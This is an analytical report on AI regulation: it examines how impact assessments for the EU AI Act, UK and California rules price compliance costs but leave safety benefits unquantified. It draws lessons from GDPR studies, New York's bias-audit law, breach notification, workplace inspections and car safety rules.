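The UK government commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to compare ways of regulating AI before it chose one. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compares two hypothetical scenarios against a baseline with no new AI rules. In one, a new central regulator oversees AI. In the other, existing regulators change their sectors' rules to cover AI-specific risks. The second scenario is useful because it treats adapting existing law as a real alternative to an AI law, which the Commission did only in part with its option 2.

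The consultants' model projects the value of the UK's AI market over ten years. In the model, regulation changes that value by banning some products, adding compliance costs, changing how much customers trust AI, and making investors more or less certain. The consultants also estimated the costs to the government and to ordinary companies that build AI for their own use. Because the counterfactual is a forecast of AI sales rather than harm, it can be used to estimate how much business a rule would cost, but not how many people existing law already protects.

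Trust is the only one of the four through which safer AI could show up as a gain. If customers trust AI more, they buy more of it and share more data, and the consultants found, on little evidence, that this could offset much of the cost of regulation. But trust is a poor measure of safety. A reassuring label could raise trust without making a product safer. A rule that stopped a lender's software from secretly discriminating might prevent a lot of harm without changing the trust of customers who never knew about the discrimination.

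The consultants call prohibition the main way of preventing harm from AI systems, but they also find that it reduces the market's value far more than other measures. Because the model includes a figure for lost sales but none for prevented harm, an effective ban on a dangerous product looks like the costliest part of the policy.

Consumer harm, such as manipulation and discrimination, appears only in the qualitative part of the study. Frontier Economics says that nobody can yet quantify the benefits of preventing it, and warns that it is "tempting to only look at the quantitative analysis". The reasons the consultants give for why the true impact could be larger than their estimate, such as lost productivity and less research, are all economic losses from regulation.

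### California's estimates and an experiment with chatbots

California's privacy agency drafted rules in 2024 on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about things such as jobs, housing and credit. Only some of the rules concern AI, but several AI bills include similar duties. Economists from Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University estimated that the package would cost businesses about $3.4 billion in the first year. Of that, $2.0 billion was for the audits, $835 million for the rules on automated decisions, $207 million for the risk assessments and the rest for updates to existing privacy rules.

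For risk assessments, the economists assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They then made three guesses at how many businesses the rule would cover, which gave total costs of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and averaged the totals. The highest total implies about 52,000 businesses. If the rule covered all of them, the average would understate the cost by over 40%.

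For automated decisions, they assumed 240–360 hours of a programmer's time, or about $22,000–33,000 per business. They based this on their "own understanding of the regulatory delta", meaning the work needed beyond what existing rules required. Existing law therefore lowers the estimated cost, as it did in the EU.

In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, for example by limiting them to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Its estimate of first-year costs fell to about $1.2 billion. As in the EU, officials could estimate what businesses would save from a weaker rule but not how much protection people would lose.

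An American policy analyst tested the California estimates by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take. All three chatbots' answers implied higher costs than the state's estimates. For risk assessments, Claude's and Grok's answers implied costs about ten times the official ones. For automated decisions, Grok's highest figure was more than six times California's. The analyst's ten-year dollar totals look about ten times too high, because the state's inputs for risk assessments add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years. If the same error affects every total, the comparisons still hold.

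The experiment is weak evidence that the official figures are too low. It had no actual compliance costs to check the answers against, and three models trained on similar text may agree because they share errors. A chatbot playing a compliance officer may also repeat the complaints that companies make about new rules. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that the official figures are too low. The US Commerce Department estimated that a proposed reporting rule for developers of advanced AI would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, and three trade associations said this was far too low.

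Official cost estimates can be too low or too high. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork. One was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

### Why do costs get numbers when safety doesn't?

The table compares the four assessments.

| Assessment | Existing law in the baseline | What gets a number | Safety benefits |
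|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 | Described, with no estimate of the harm left | Compliance costs | "Not quantifiable" |
| Digital Omnibus, 2025 | Includes the AI Act on its original dates | Savings | Expected to stay the same |
| UK study, 2023 | Stays as it is | AI sales and costs | In words only |
| California, 2024 | Reduces the hours of extra work | Compliance costs | No figure for automated decisions |

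One explanation is that the benefits are small. Officials who want a law have good reason to publicize the lives it would save, so their silence may mean that they expect it to save few. The Commission's assumptions partly support this, since it thought suppliers of high-risk systems would be careful even without the law.

But the Commission also gave no figures for greater trust, legal certainty and wider use of AI, its main arguments for the law, and it is unlikely to have thought those benefits were small. Agencies count benefits where they have good records. NHTSA could estimate that its automatic-braking rule would save at least 360 lives a year because police record fatal crashes and engineers can test brakes. California's economists put a dollar value on the cybercrime that the audits would prevent, but not on unfair automated decisions. Agencies seem to leave benefits out more because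 they lack data than because the benefits are small.

Even so, "impossible to calculate" is too strong. The Commission put safety and fundamental rights on the same line of the table. Violations of rights are hard to price, but safety regulators routinely put a value on injuries from machines and medical devices. A wide range of estimates for those products would have been more useful than a blank. For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues used published usage data to make a rough count of harmful conversations.

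Costs are also easier to count because an analyst can work them out largely from the text of the rule. The estimated hours of paperwork don't depend on how many injuries the rule prevents. To estimate benefits, the analyst has to forecast harm, how companies would behave without the rule and how well the measure would work. The Commission has a political reason to count costs too, because it has promised to cut yearly administrative costs by €37.5 billion by 2029 and every estimated saving helps it towards that target.

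The lack of figures for safety benefits is therefore weak evidence about whether AI rules make people much safer. But it does affect decisions, because people can easily read a blank as zero when the costs are given in euros.

### Should new rules have to pass an innovation test?

In 2013 a group of chief executives asked the EU to adopt an "innovation principle", which would have officials consider the effect on innovation whenever they propose a precautionary law. Supporters argue that lost innovation is easy to overlook, as Chisholm does about delayed drugs.

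Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, sees the principle as a way for industries with risky products to get around EU safety rules. Officials also already do much of this checking. In 2021, the European Commission examined competitiveness, innovation and the burden on small companies, and its 2025 working document has separate annexes on competitiveness and small companies.

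An innovation test can also count a rule's intended effect as a loss. The Commission gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its supplier doesn't have to stop it discriminating against women. A test that recorded the lost sales but not the discrimination prevented would make the rule look as if it had no benefit. But the test could help to find lives lost because a rule kept a useful product off the market. It would do that best if officials also had to estimate a range for the harm the rule prevents, as carefully as they estimate hours of paperwork.

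## What does the GDPR show about adding a new layer of technology law?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, adopted in April 2016. Organisations had to comply from 25 May 2018. It covers nearly any use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Organisations need a legal basis, such as consent, to use the data. They must keep it secure, report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and let people see, correct and delete their records. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

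Economists have studied the GDPR more closely than any other technology law of its size, so it gives a rough idea of how much a new layer of law can change. It has also become part of the existing law for AI, because it covers personal data in a chatbot's training set or a hiring tool's scores.

The GDPR added a layer to existing law. It replaced a 1995 directive, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls it "an extension and refinement" of the older requirements. The biggest change may have been the penalties. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reports that before 2018 regulators enforced some privacy laws so little that companies could get away with ignoring them, and that the new fines changed what companies expected.

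Studies of what happened after May 2018 therefore measure the marginal effect of moving from old duties with weak penalties to somewhat wider duties with heavy penalties. They can't separate the effect of the duties from that of the penalties. If the penalties caused most of the effect, the EU might have achieved much of it by attaching large fines to its existing rules.

### What it cost companies

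The most alarming estimate comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that in the long run people would get about a third less value from apps.

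This estimate is also one of the weaker ones because it rests on a before-and-after comparison. In a 2022 reply, University of Oxford researchers object that the study has no control group and probably overestimates the exits. For instance, the data would look much the same if Google had removed old apps from its store in the same months. The estimate also leaves out any gain in privacy, although NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive.

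In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) studied 1,084 online firms that use Adobe's software to measure their web traffic. After the GDPR took effect, the page views and revenue that Adobe recorded from EU users fell by 12%, using the same websites a year earlier as the comparison. But Adobe stops recording people who refuse consent, even if they keep browsing and buying. In *Balancing act*, a brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Goldberg estimates that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users refused consent and that the real loss of revenue was at least 0.4%.

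At one end of that range, nearly all of the 12% comes from people using a right the law gave them. An analyst who treated recorded sales as actual sales would then overstate the damage by a factor of 30 and count a privacy gain as an economic loss.

Johnson reports a difference-in-differences study in which the number of venture capital deals for EU technology firms also fell after the GDPR, by 26% relative to the comparison countries. Some of that investment may have moved to firms elsewhere, which would make the estimated fall too large.

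Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that the GDPR affected firms like a 22% rise in the cost of data. Data is a small share of most firms' spending, so production costs rose by only 0.1–0.6%, or €18.1 billion a year across the industries they studied.

These four findings are about economic side effects. Johnson describes a survey of Polish students, done before the GDPR took effect, that gives a rough figure for the benefit. On average, the students would have paid €6.50 a month for four of the GDPR's rights. Across 450 million people, that is about €35 billion a year, nearly twice Demirer and colleagues' cost estimate. Neither figure is very reliable. Students may not resemble other Europeans, people already had some of these rights under the directive, and the cost figure leaves out any lost innovation.

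### How much less data companies collect

Demirer and colleagues also measured something closer to protection. Using seven years of a large cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of firms, they compared EU firms with American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they would have without it.

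Hackers can't steal data that a company doesn't keep, so storing less should reduce exposure. But the measure is crude because it counts gigabytes of any kind. A firm could cut its storage by a quarter by deleting old video while keeping every customer's medical history. The study also excluded multinationals so that each firm would fall clearly inside or outside the law. Regulators have aimed nearly all their largest fines at multinationals, so the firms in the study cut back without much risk of a big fine.

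The GDPR gave some people more privacy but may have reduced it for others. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) studied an advertising company that tracks visitors across many travel websites with cookies, small files that identify a browser. After the GDPR, the company saw 12.5% fewer cookies at European sites, relative to sites in countries without the law. But the remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning the company was more likely to see them again.

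The likely reason is that some privacy-minded people had been deleting their cookies. Someone who did so before each of five visits looked like five visitors, which made everyone harder to track. Once those people could refuse cookies, these false visitors disappeared from the data. Advertisers then bid more for the visitors who were left, and the fall in the company's advertising revenue was not statistically significant. Whether the remaining visitors are worse off depends on how companies use the more accurate data. They may benefit from better-targeted hotel offers, but they would be worse off if companies charged higher prices to people who seem keen to travel.

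The evidence on website trackers is mixed. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares publishers that the law covers with publishers that it doesn't. Covered sites had 7.3 more trackers than the others before the GDPR and 3.4 more afterwards, so the law left them with an average of 22.8 trackers instead of 26.7, a cut of 15%.

Johnson, however, cites several studies in which websites dropped outside vendors in May 2018 but were using as many as before within months. Both findings could be right if sites outside the law were adding trackers in the meantime. Among the 27,000 sites covered in the SIEPR brief, vendors returned faster in countries whose regulators had a reputation for leniency. No regulator fined this industry until the end of 2020. Google's share of the vendor market rose from 28.8% to 31.9% just after the law took effect,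 even as fewer companies were collecting data.

### Did fewer people come to harm?

Few studies measure harm itself. The number of reported data breaches is nearly useless as a measure of harm, because the GDPR made reporting compulsory. European regulators received an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, up from 363 a year earlier, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

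*The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) avoids this problem by counting the stolen data that criminals trade online, which doesn't depend on what companies admit. The records come from a security company that collects data packages from criminal marketplaces. Frailey sorted the packages by whether the GDPR covered the organisation that lost the data, and compared countries quarter by quarter from January 2017 to November 2023. The number of packages from covered countries fell by about 60% relative to the rest.

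The total number of stolen records didn't fall by a statistically significant amount, because the packages that hackers still sold were bigger, by nearly 70% in the long run. Frailey argues that the law made small targets hardly worth attacking, so hackers concentrated on large ones. UK surveys fit this explanation. Organisations with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 95% of reported breaches in 2017 and 48% in 2022.

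If these estimates are right, 40% as many packages, each 70% larger, would still contain about a third fewer records (0.4 × 1.7 = 0.68). The data may be too noisy to detect a fall of that size, since most countries had no packages in most quarters, while more than a billion records appeared in some. The count could also mislead because a company that fears a fine has more reason to pay a ransom quietly, and data that hackers never sell doesn't show up in a marketplace.

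The University of East Anglia reports that Fabio Motoki and Jedson Pinto instead compared 1,013 American firms, some of which were subject to the GDPR because they handled Europeans' data. After 2018, the firms subject to the GDPR together had about 10 fewer breaches a year, mainly because hacking and malware breaches fell. The researchers estimate that this prevented up to 34 million records a year from leaking and saved the firms $205–561 million a year. The true reduction could be larger, because a duty to report breaches should increase the number recorded.

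The comparison group is healthcare, banking and insurance firms, chosen because strict data laws already covered them. That choice assumes that a new layer of law adds almost nothing where existing law is already strong, which is plausible but close to the question at issue. Anything that affected hospitals or banks in particular would also distort the result.

Motoki and Pinto also found that exposed firms lost $42–76 billion in market value in the week enforcement began. Saving $205–561 million a year indefinitely is worth about $4–11 billion today at a 5% discount rate, so on these numbers shareholders lost far more than they gained. But the savings include only the firms' own avoided costs, not the avoided harm to people whose data would have leaked.

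France's data-protection authority, CNIL (2025), tried to put a monetary value on the GDPR's security benefits. It cites two studies estimating that data-breach notification cuts identity theft by 2.5% and 6.1%. GRC Report's *GDPR's Quiet Cybersecurity Payoff* gives CNIL's result as €585 million to €1.4 billion in avoided losses. Dividing each end of that range by the matching percentage gives about €23 billion, so CNIL seems to have applied both percentages to the same estimate of identity-theft losses. If so, the result assumes that notification works as well in Europe as in those studies, and doesn't measure the GDPR's own effect. Other economists found no fall in breaches or in the misuse of data after American notification laws took effect.

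### Fines

DLA Piper counts €7.1 billion in GDPR fines up to January 2026, about €1.2 billion of it in the latest year. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion, France €1.1 billion and Luxembourg €747 million, so these three countries account for 83% of the total. Almost all of Luxembourg's total comes from one fine on Amazon.

Nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies. Ireland's share is so high because, under the one-stop shop system, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Most of the 1,279 fines that Johnson found on a public list in September 2022 were €10,000 or less.

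Critics say that regulators rarely punish anyone. The Austrian privacy group noyb used the authorities' own statistics to calculate in January 2025 that only about 1.3% of cases had ended in a fine. Regulators answer that they can also warn companies or order changes, and the Dutch authority's recent work on cookie banners supports them. It sent warnings to about 100 organisations whose banners had no visible button for refusing tracking, and about 70% fixed them (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Visitors to those sites can now refuse tracking as easily as accept it, but a count of fines would not include these changes.

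Fines can also go unpaid for years. Amazon was fined €746 million in 2021, and the first court to hear its appeal upheld the fine in March 2025. In Ireland, a company has to pay only after a court has confirmed the fine or rejected an appeal, and the state has so far collected a small fraction of its €4.04 billion in fines. DLA Piper notes that companies have won appeals against fines in most countries. The threat of a fine may still change what companies do, but companies that have watched a dozen of these cases will give it less weight because payment can be delayed for years and they might win an appeal.

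### AI companies under the GDPR

Clearview AI settled American claims over its scraping of photographs, but by late 2025 it hadn't paid its fines in the EU. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the GDPR doesn't apply to it. In late 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator on jurisdiction in October 2025. American plaintiffs got a settlement because Clearview does business where they sued, whereas European regulators can't easily reach its assets.

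Italy's case against OpenAI went further but later failed. Italy issued the order that cut off ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data for training.

The formal investigation took much longer. In December 2024 the Italian authority announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without "an adequate legal basis" (ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the decision). The authority also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about training.

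A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court found Italy had no power to decide the case under the one-stop-shop rules, but didn't clear OpenAI. OpenAI had no European base when the investigation began, but opened one in Ireland before it ended. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the decision had been the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

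Disputes over training data have mostly ended in negotiation. In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the posts in question. Meta paused similar plans that summer after the regulator objected. In 2025, after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to block the plans, Meta went ahead and gave users a way to object. Both companies relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent if the company's reasons outweigh the effect on people.

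Courts and regulators regularly apply the GDPR to less famous AI systems. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of their credit score if it decisively influenced a company's decision about them. If the company turned them down soon after receiving the score, courts will presume that the score was decisive. Gibson Dunn also describes a Spanish regulator's warning about an AI tool for ranking job applicants that an organisation hadn't yet switched on. The regulator said that the organisation must assess the risks first, and that a human reviewer must be able to depart from the score.

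The AI Act classifies credit scoring and hiring as high-risk uses and will also require risk management and human oversight for them. An analyst who credited the AI Act with all the human review of hiring scores in Spain would count some protection that the GDPR already requires. The size of this overcount depends on how many employers obey the GDPR now, and nobody has good figures for that.

### Proposals to loosen the GDPR

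The baseline of existing law is also changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The changes would narrow the definition of personal data and add an article, 88c, letting companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Organisations would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The Commission says the changes preserve the same standard of protection, according to a paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states.

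Digital-rights groups disagree. EDRi (2026) objects that if the definition of personal data depends on what each company can do with a dataset, the same file could be covered by the law for one company and not for another. Member states also explicitly opposed article 88c in April 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported, although the EU's two data-protection bodies had accepted it with safeguards. The position the Council agreed on 21 October keeps the current definition, but adds that data with the names replaced by codes isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. It also keeps an exception for processing sensitive data in AI systems, with more safeguards. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

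Losing article 88c may matter less than either side suggests, since companies already rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training AI, and courts have let at least one do so. The change to breach reporting could have a larger effect on what anyone can learn about the law. If the threshold rises, notifications will probably drop sharply from 443 a day, and that drop won't be evidence that fewer breaches happened.

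The UK has already loosened its version of the GDPR. A 2025 act lets organisations make fully automated decisions about people, for example in recruitment, without meeting the strict conditions that used to apply, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. Because existing law is now weaker, a British law on AI in hiring would add more protection than it would have in 2024.

### What carries over to AI rules

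The lesson about enforcement seems the most likely to transfer to AI regulation. Websites cut their trackers when they expected fines, then restored many of them when no fines came. Anyone can check for trackers by loading a web page, but it is much harder for outsiders to check whether an AI developer ran the safety tests it promised, so a lapse could go unnoticed for longer. The evidence also suggests that uptake can be high in a rule's first months and fall later, which an evaluation that stopped after six months would miss.

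Delays like those under the GDPR should also occur under an AI law, though their length depends on the enforcement tool. Italy's urgent order led to changes in ChatGPT in about four weeks, while the fine took 20 months to impose and was gone 15 months later. An AI law that relies mainly on penalties after an investigation is likely to be as slow as the fine.

Cross-border problems will probably be different under the AI Act. It has no one-stop shop for high-risk systems, so a company can't escape an Italian regulator by opening an office in Dublin, but regulators in 27 countries may reach different conclusions about the same hiring tool. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, which avoids both problems but makes enforcement depend on one office's staff and willingness to act. Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that fines may be hard to collect from a developer abroad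 with no European business to lose, such as one that only publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

The economic estimates transfer less well to AI law. The GDPR works like a tax on personal data. Demirer and colleagues say it affects more than 20 million firms, and it burdened small firms more than large ones. The American frontier laws apply to a handful of developers and raise the cost of releasing a powerful model, so the fall in data storage and the disappearance of apps under the GDPR are no guide to their effects. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so if it changed competition at all, it would tend to help smaller rivals. The AI Act's high-risk duties are a closer match to the GDPR because they apply to small suppliers too.

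Data breaches happen every day and leave records that researchers can count. Even so, Frailey did not trace the GDPR's effect on the trade in stolen data until 2024, and nobody yet knows whether fewer people had their data stolen. It will be harder to measure an AI rule's effect on manipulation or unfair scoring, because victims often never learn what happened.

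## What has been measured for other rules added to existing law?

Researchers have followed New York City's Local Law 144, which targets unfair scoring of job applicants, since it took effect in July 2023, though such unfairness is hard to measure. Outside AI, economists have spent decades studying rules on data breaches, workplace inspections and car design. In each case, officials added a duty and left the older liability in force.

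### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit, a public summary of the results and a notice to candidates, in addition to what discrimination law already requires. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects candidates of each sex and race, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool.

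For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report (5%) and 13 with a notice (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had a report.

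The 95% of employers without a visible report were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered. An employer without a visible report might also use no such software, be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. Or it might be breaking the law, because it doesn't know the law exists or is hiding a bad result.

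Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many of the others should have. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs, an effect of the law that a search for audit reports would miss.

Existing law may partly explain why employers don't publish their audits. A single continuing violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to anyone suing for discrimination, and such a suit can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8.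 But only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below it. Fear of lawsuits should make employers fairer, but it also seems to make them less willing to comply with Local Law 144.

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them and had found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and when the researchers accounted for the missing data, they found that tools that appeared to pass could often have failed.

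A complete audit can still miss discrimination, because the city lets employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But when each job was assessed separately, as under federal guidelines, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to such positions. The data predate the law's start, so they don't measure its effect, but they suggest that e, the share of harm the measure prevents, could be low even if every employer published an audit.

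The city's enforcer, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did little to find out who was complying. A New York State Comptroller review of the law's first two years called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department received only two complaints in the period, Hoodline (2026) reports.

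The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But two complaints are no evidence of compliance, because the hotline was broken and applicants can't tell whether software rejected them. All 32 companies in the review had published audits, so it couldn't detect violations by companies that had published nothing. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's then head told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but declined to start looking for violations that no one had complained about.

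### Data-breach notification

California's law requiring companies to tell people when their data has leaked took effect in 2003, and every other state eventually passed a similar law. Companies could already be sued over careless security, but victims of identity theft rarely know which company lost their data. The new laws were meant to make companies spend more on security to avoid embarrassment, and to let people protect themselves after a leak.

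*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares states that adopted these laws at different times, using identity-theft complaints to the FTC. The first draft, in 2008, found no statistically significant effect. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported that a later version found a reduction of about 2%, and in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* he attributed the laws' limited success partly to factors other than the laws themselves. The published version, which used more years of data, estimated a 6.1% reduction.

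Schneier's reasons were that people had started reporting identity theft more often and that most of it doesn't begin with a stolen corporate database. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that company breaches caused no more than 35% of known cases. In the formula, r is therefore small, because even a law that ended all such breaches would leave about two-thirds of identity theft in place.

The estimate may also be too low, because breach letters can prompt people to report thefts and because national companies may have improved their security in every state at once.

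Later work suggests that the details of data breach notification laws matter. The laws differ in whether companies must also tell regulators, who can enforce the duty, and how likely harm must be before a company has to send notices. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research that uses identity-theft reports since 2000 and compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes whether the laws work as "far from settled", some twenty years after the first one.

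### Random workplace inspections

The most convincing study of an added layer of regulation is about workplace safety in California, where the state regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. Employers already had to follow safety standards and compensate injured workers, so the study measures what an inspection adds to those requirements.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. These figures imply that the average injury cost about 19% less (0.74 / 0.91 = 0.81), so inspections probably prevented serious injuries more than minor ones. The researchers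 found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) studied only single-plant firms, and large companies may respond differently.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same researchers' later study of a federal programme that inspects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Those inspections also cut serious injuries by about 9%, over five years.

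### Car safety and riskier driving

In the 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman compared actual road deaths with a forecast of how many people would have died without these rules, and found no benefit. In *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016), he recalled that the rules seemed to have caused more accidents. His explanation was that drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and other road users were killed. In the formula, those extra deaths belong in D, the harm that a rule displaces or adds.

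Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, reasoned that if drivers took more risks after the rules, the rules had probably made crashes less harmful than the market alone would have, because drivers wouldn't have reacted to protection they were going to get anyway.

Other researchers disputed the size of the offset. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths in crashes. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but much larger gains from the devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found that the rules had cut deaths, with little or no offset.

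Narrower versions of the idea still have support. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individual drivers instead of national totals and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. But the drivers had mostly chosen those features, and cautious people were more likely to choose them, so the result doesn't directly apply to a compulsory rule.

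The 1960s car safety rules probably saved many lives, and drivers probably offset some of the gain by driving less carefully. The debate over the rules' effect lasted because they applied to the whole country at once, so Peltzman had no comparison group and had to rely on a forecast of deaths without the rules. Some AI rules could have a similar offset. For example, a recruiter might check fewer rejections by hand once a tool has passed its bias audit.

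### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order is specific to automation but needed no new statute, because NHTSA used its general powers over vehicle makers. It is the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026).

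Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, used data collected under the order to analyse 1,493 crashes in which the automated system was engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash. But there seems to be no published estimate of how many crashes the order has prevented. Nobody collected comparable national reports before 2021, and the order doesn't require companies to report the miles they drive, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

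The count has also changed for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many crashes in which a car with driver assistance had to be towed but nobody went to hospital (Consumer Reports, *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*).

Any safety benefit probably comes from helping existing law work. Cruise's penalty, for example, was for leaving information out of reports that this order required. A regulator that hears about a crash within days can open an investigation and seek a recall under powers it already had. Researchers could therefore check whether recalls of automated vehicles now come sooner after the first crash, which is easier to measure than the number of crashes prevented.

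### Why some effects are measurable

| Added rule | Who checks compliance | Who records the harm | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audits | A city department, mostly after complaints | Nobody, job by job | None available |
| Breach notification | State officials, after a breach | Victims who complain to the FTC | Identity theft down by 0–6% |
| California inspections | Inspectors on site | The workers' compensation system | Injuries down 9%, costs down 26% |
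| 1960s car standards | The federal regulator | Police and death records | From no net gain to a large one |
| Automated-vehicle crash reports | The federal regulator | The companies that report | None available |

The inspection study could measure what inspections added because the older law already produced the necessary records: injured workers claim compensation whether or not an inspector has visited. Discrimination law produces no similar records for hiring, since few rejected applicants sue.

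A rule's effect is also easier to measure when compliance is easy to see. Nobody doubted that carmakers had installed seat belts, so the dispute was only about how drivers reacted. Under Local Law 144, researchers disagree even about which employers have a duty. But even for cars, good records and near-total compliance didn't settle the dispute, because there was no group of drivers without the rules to compare.

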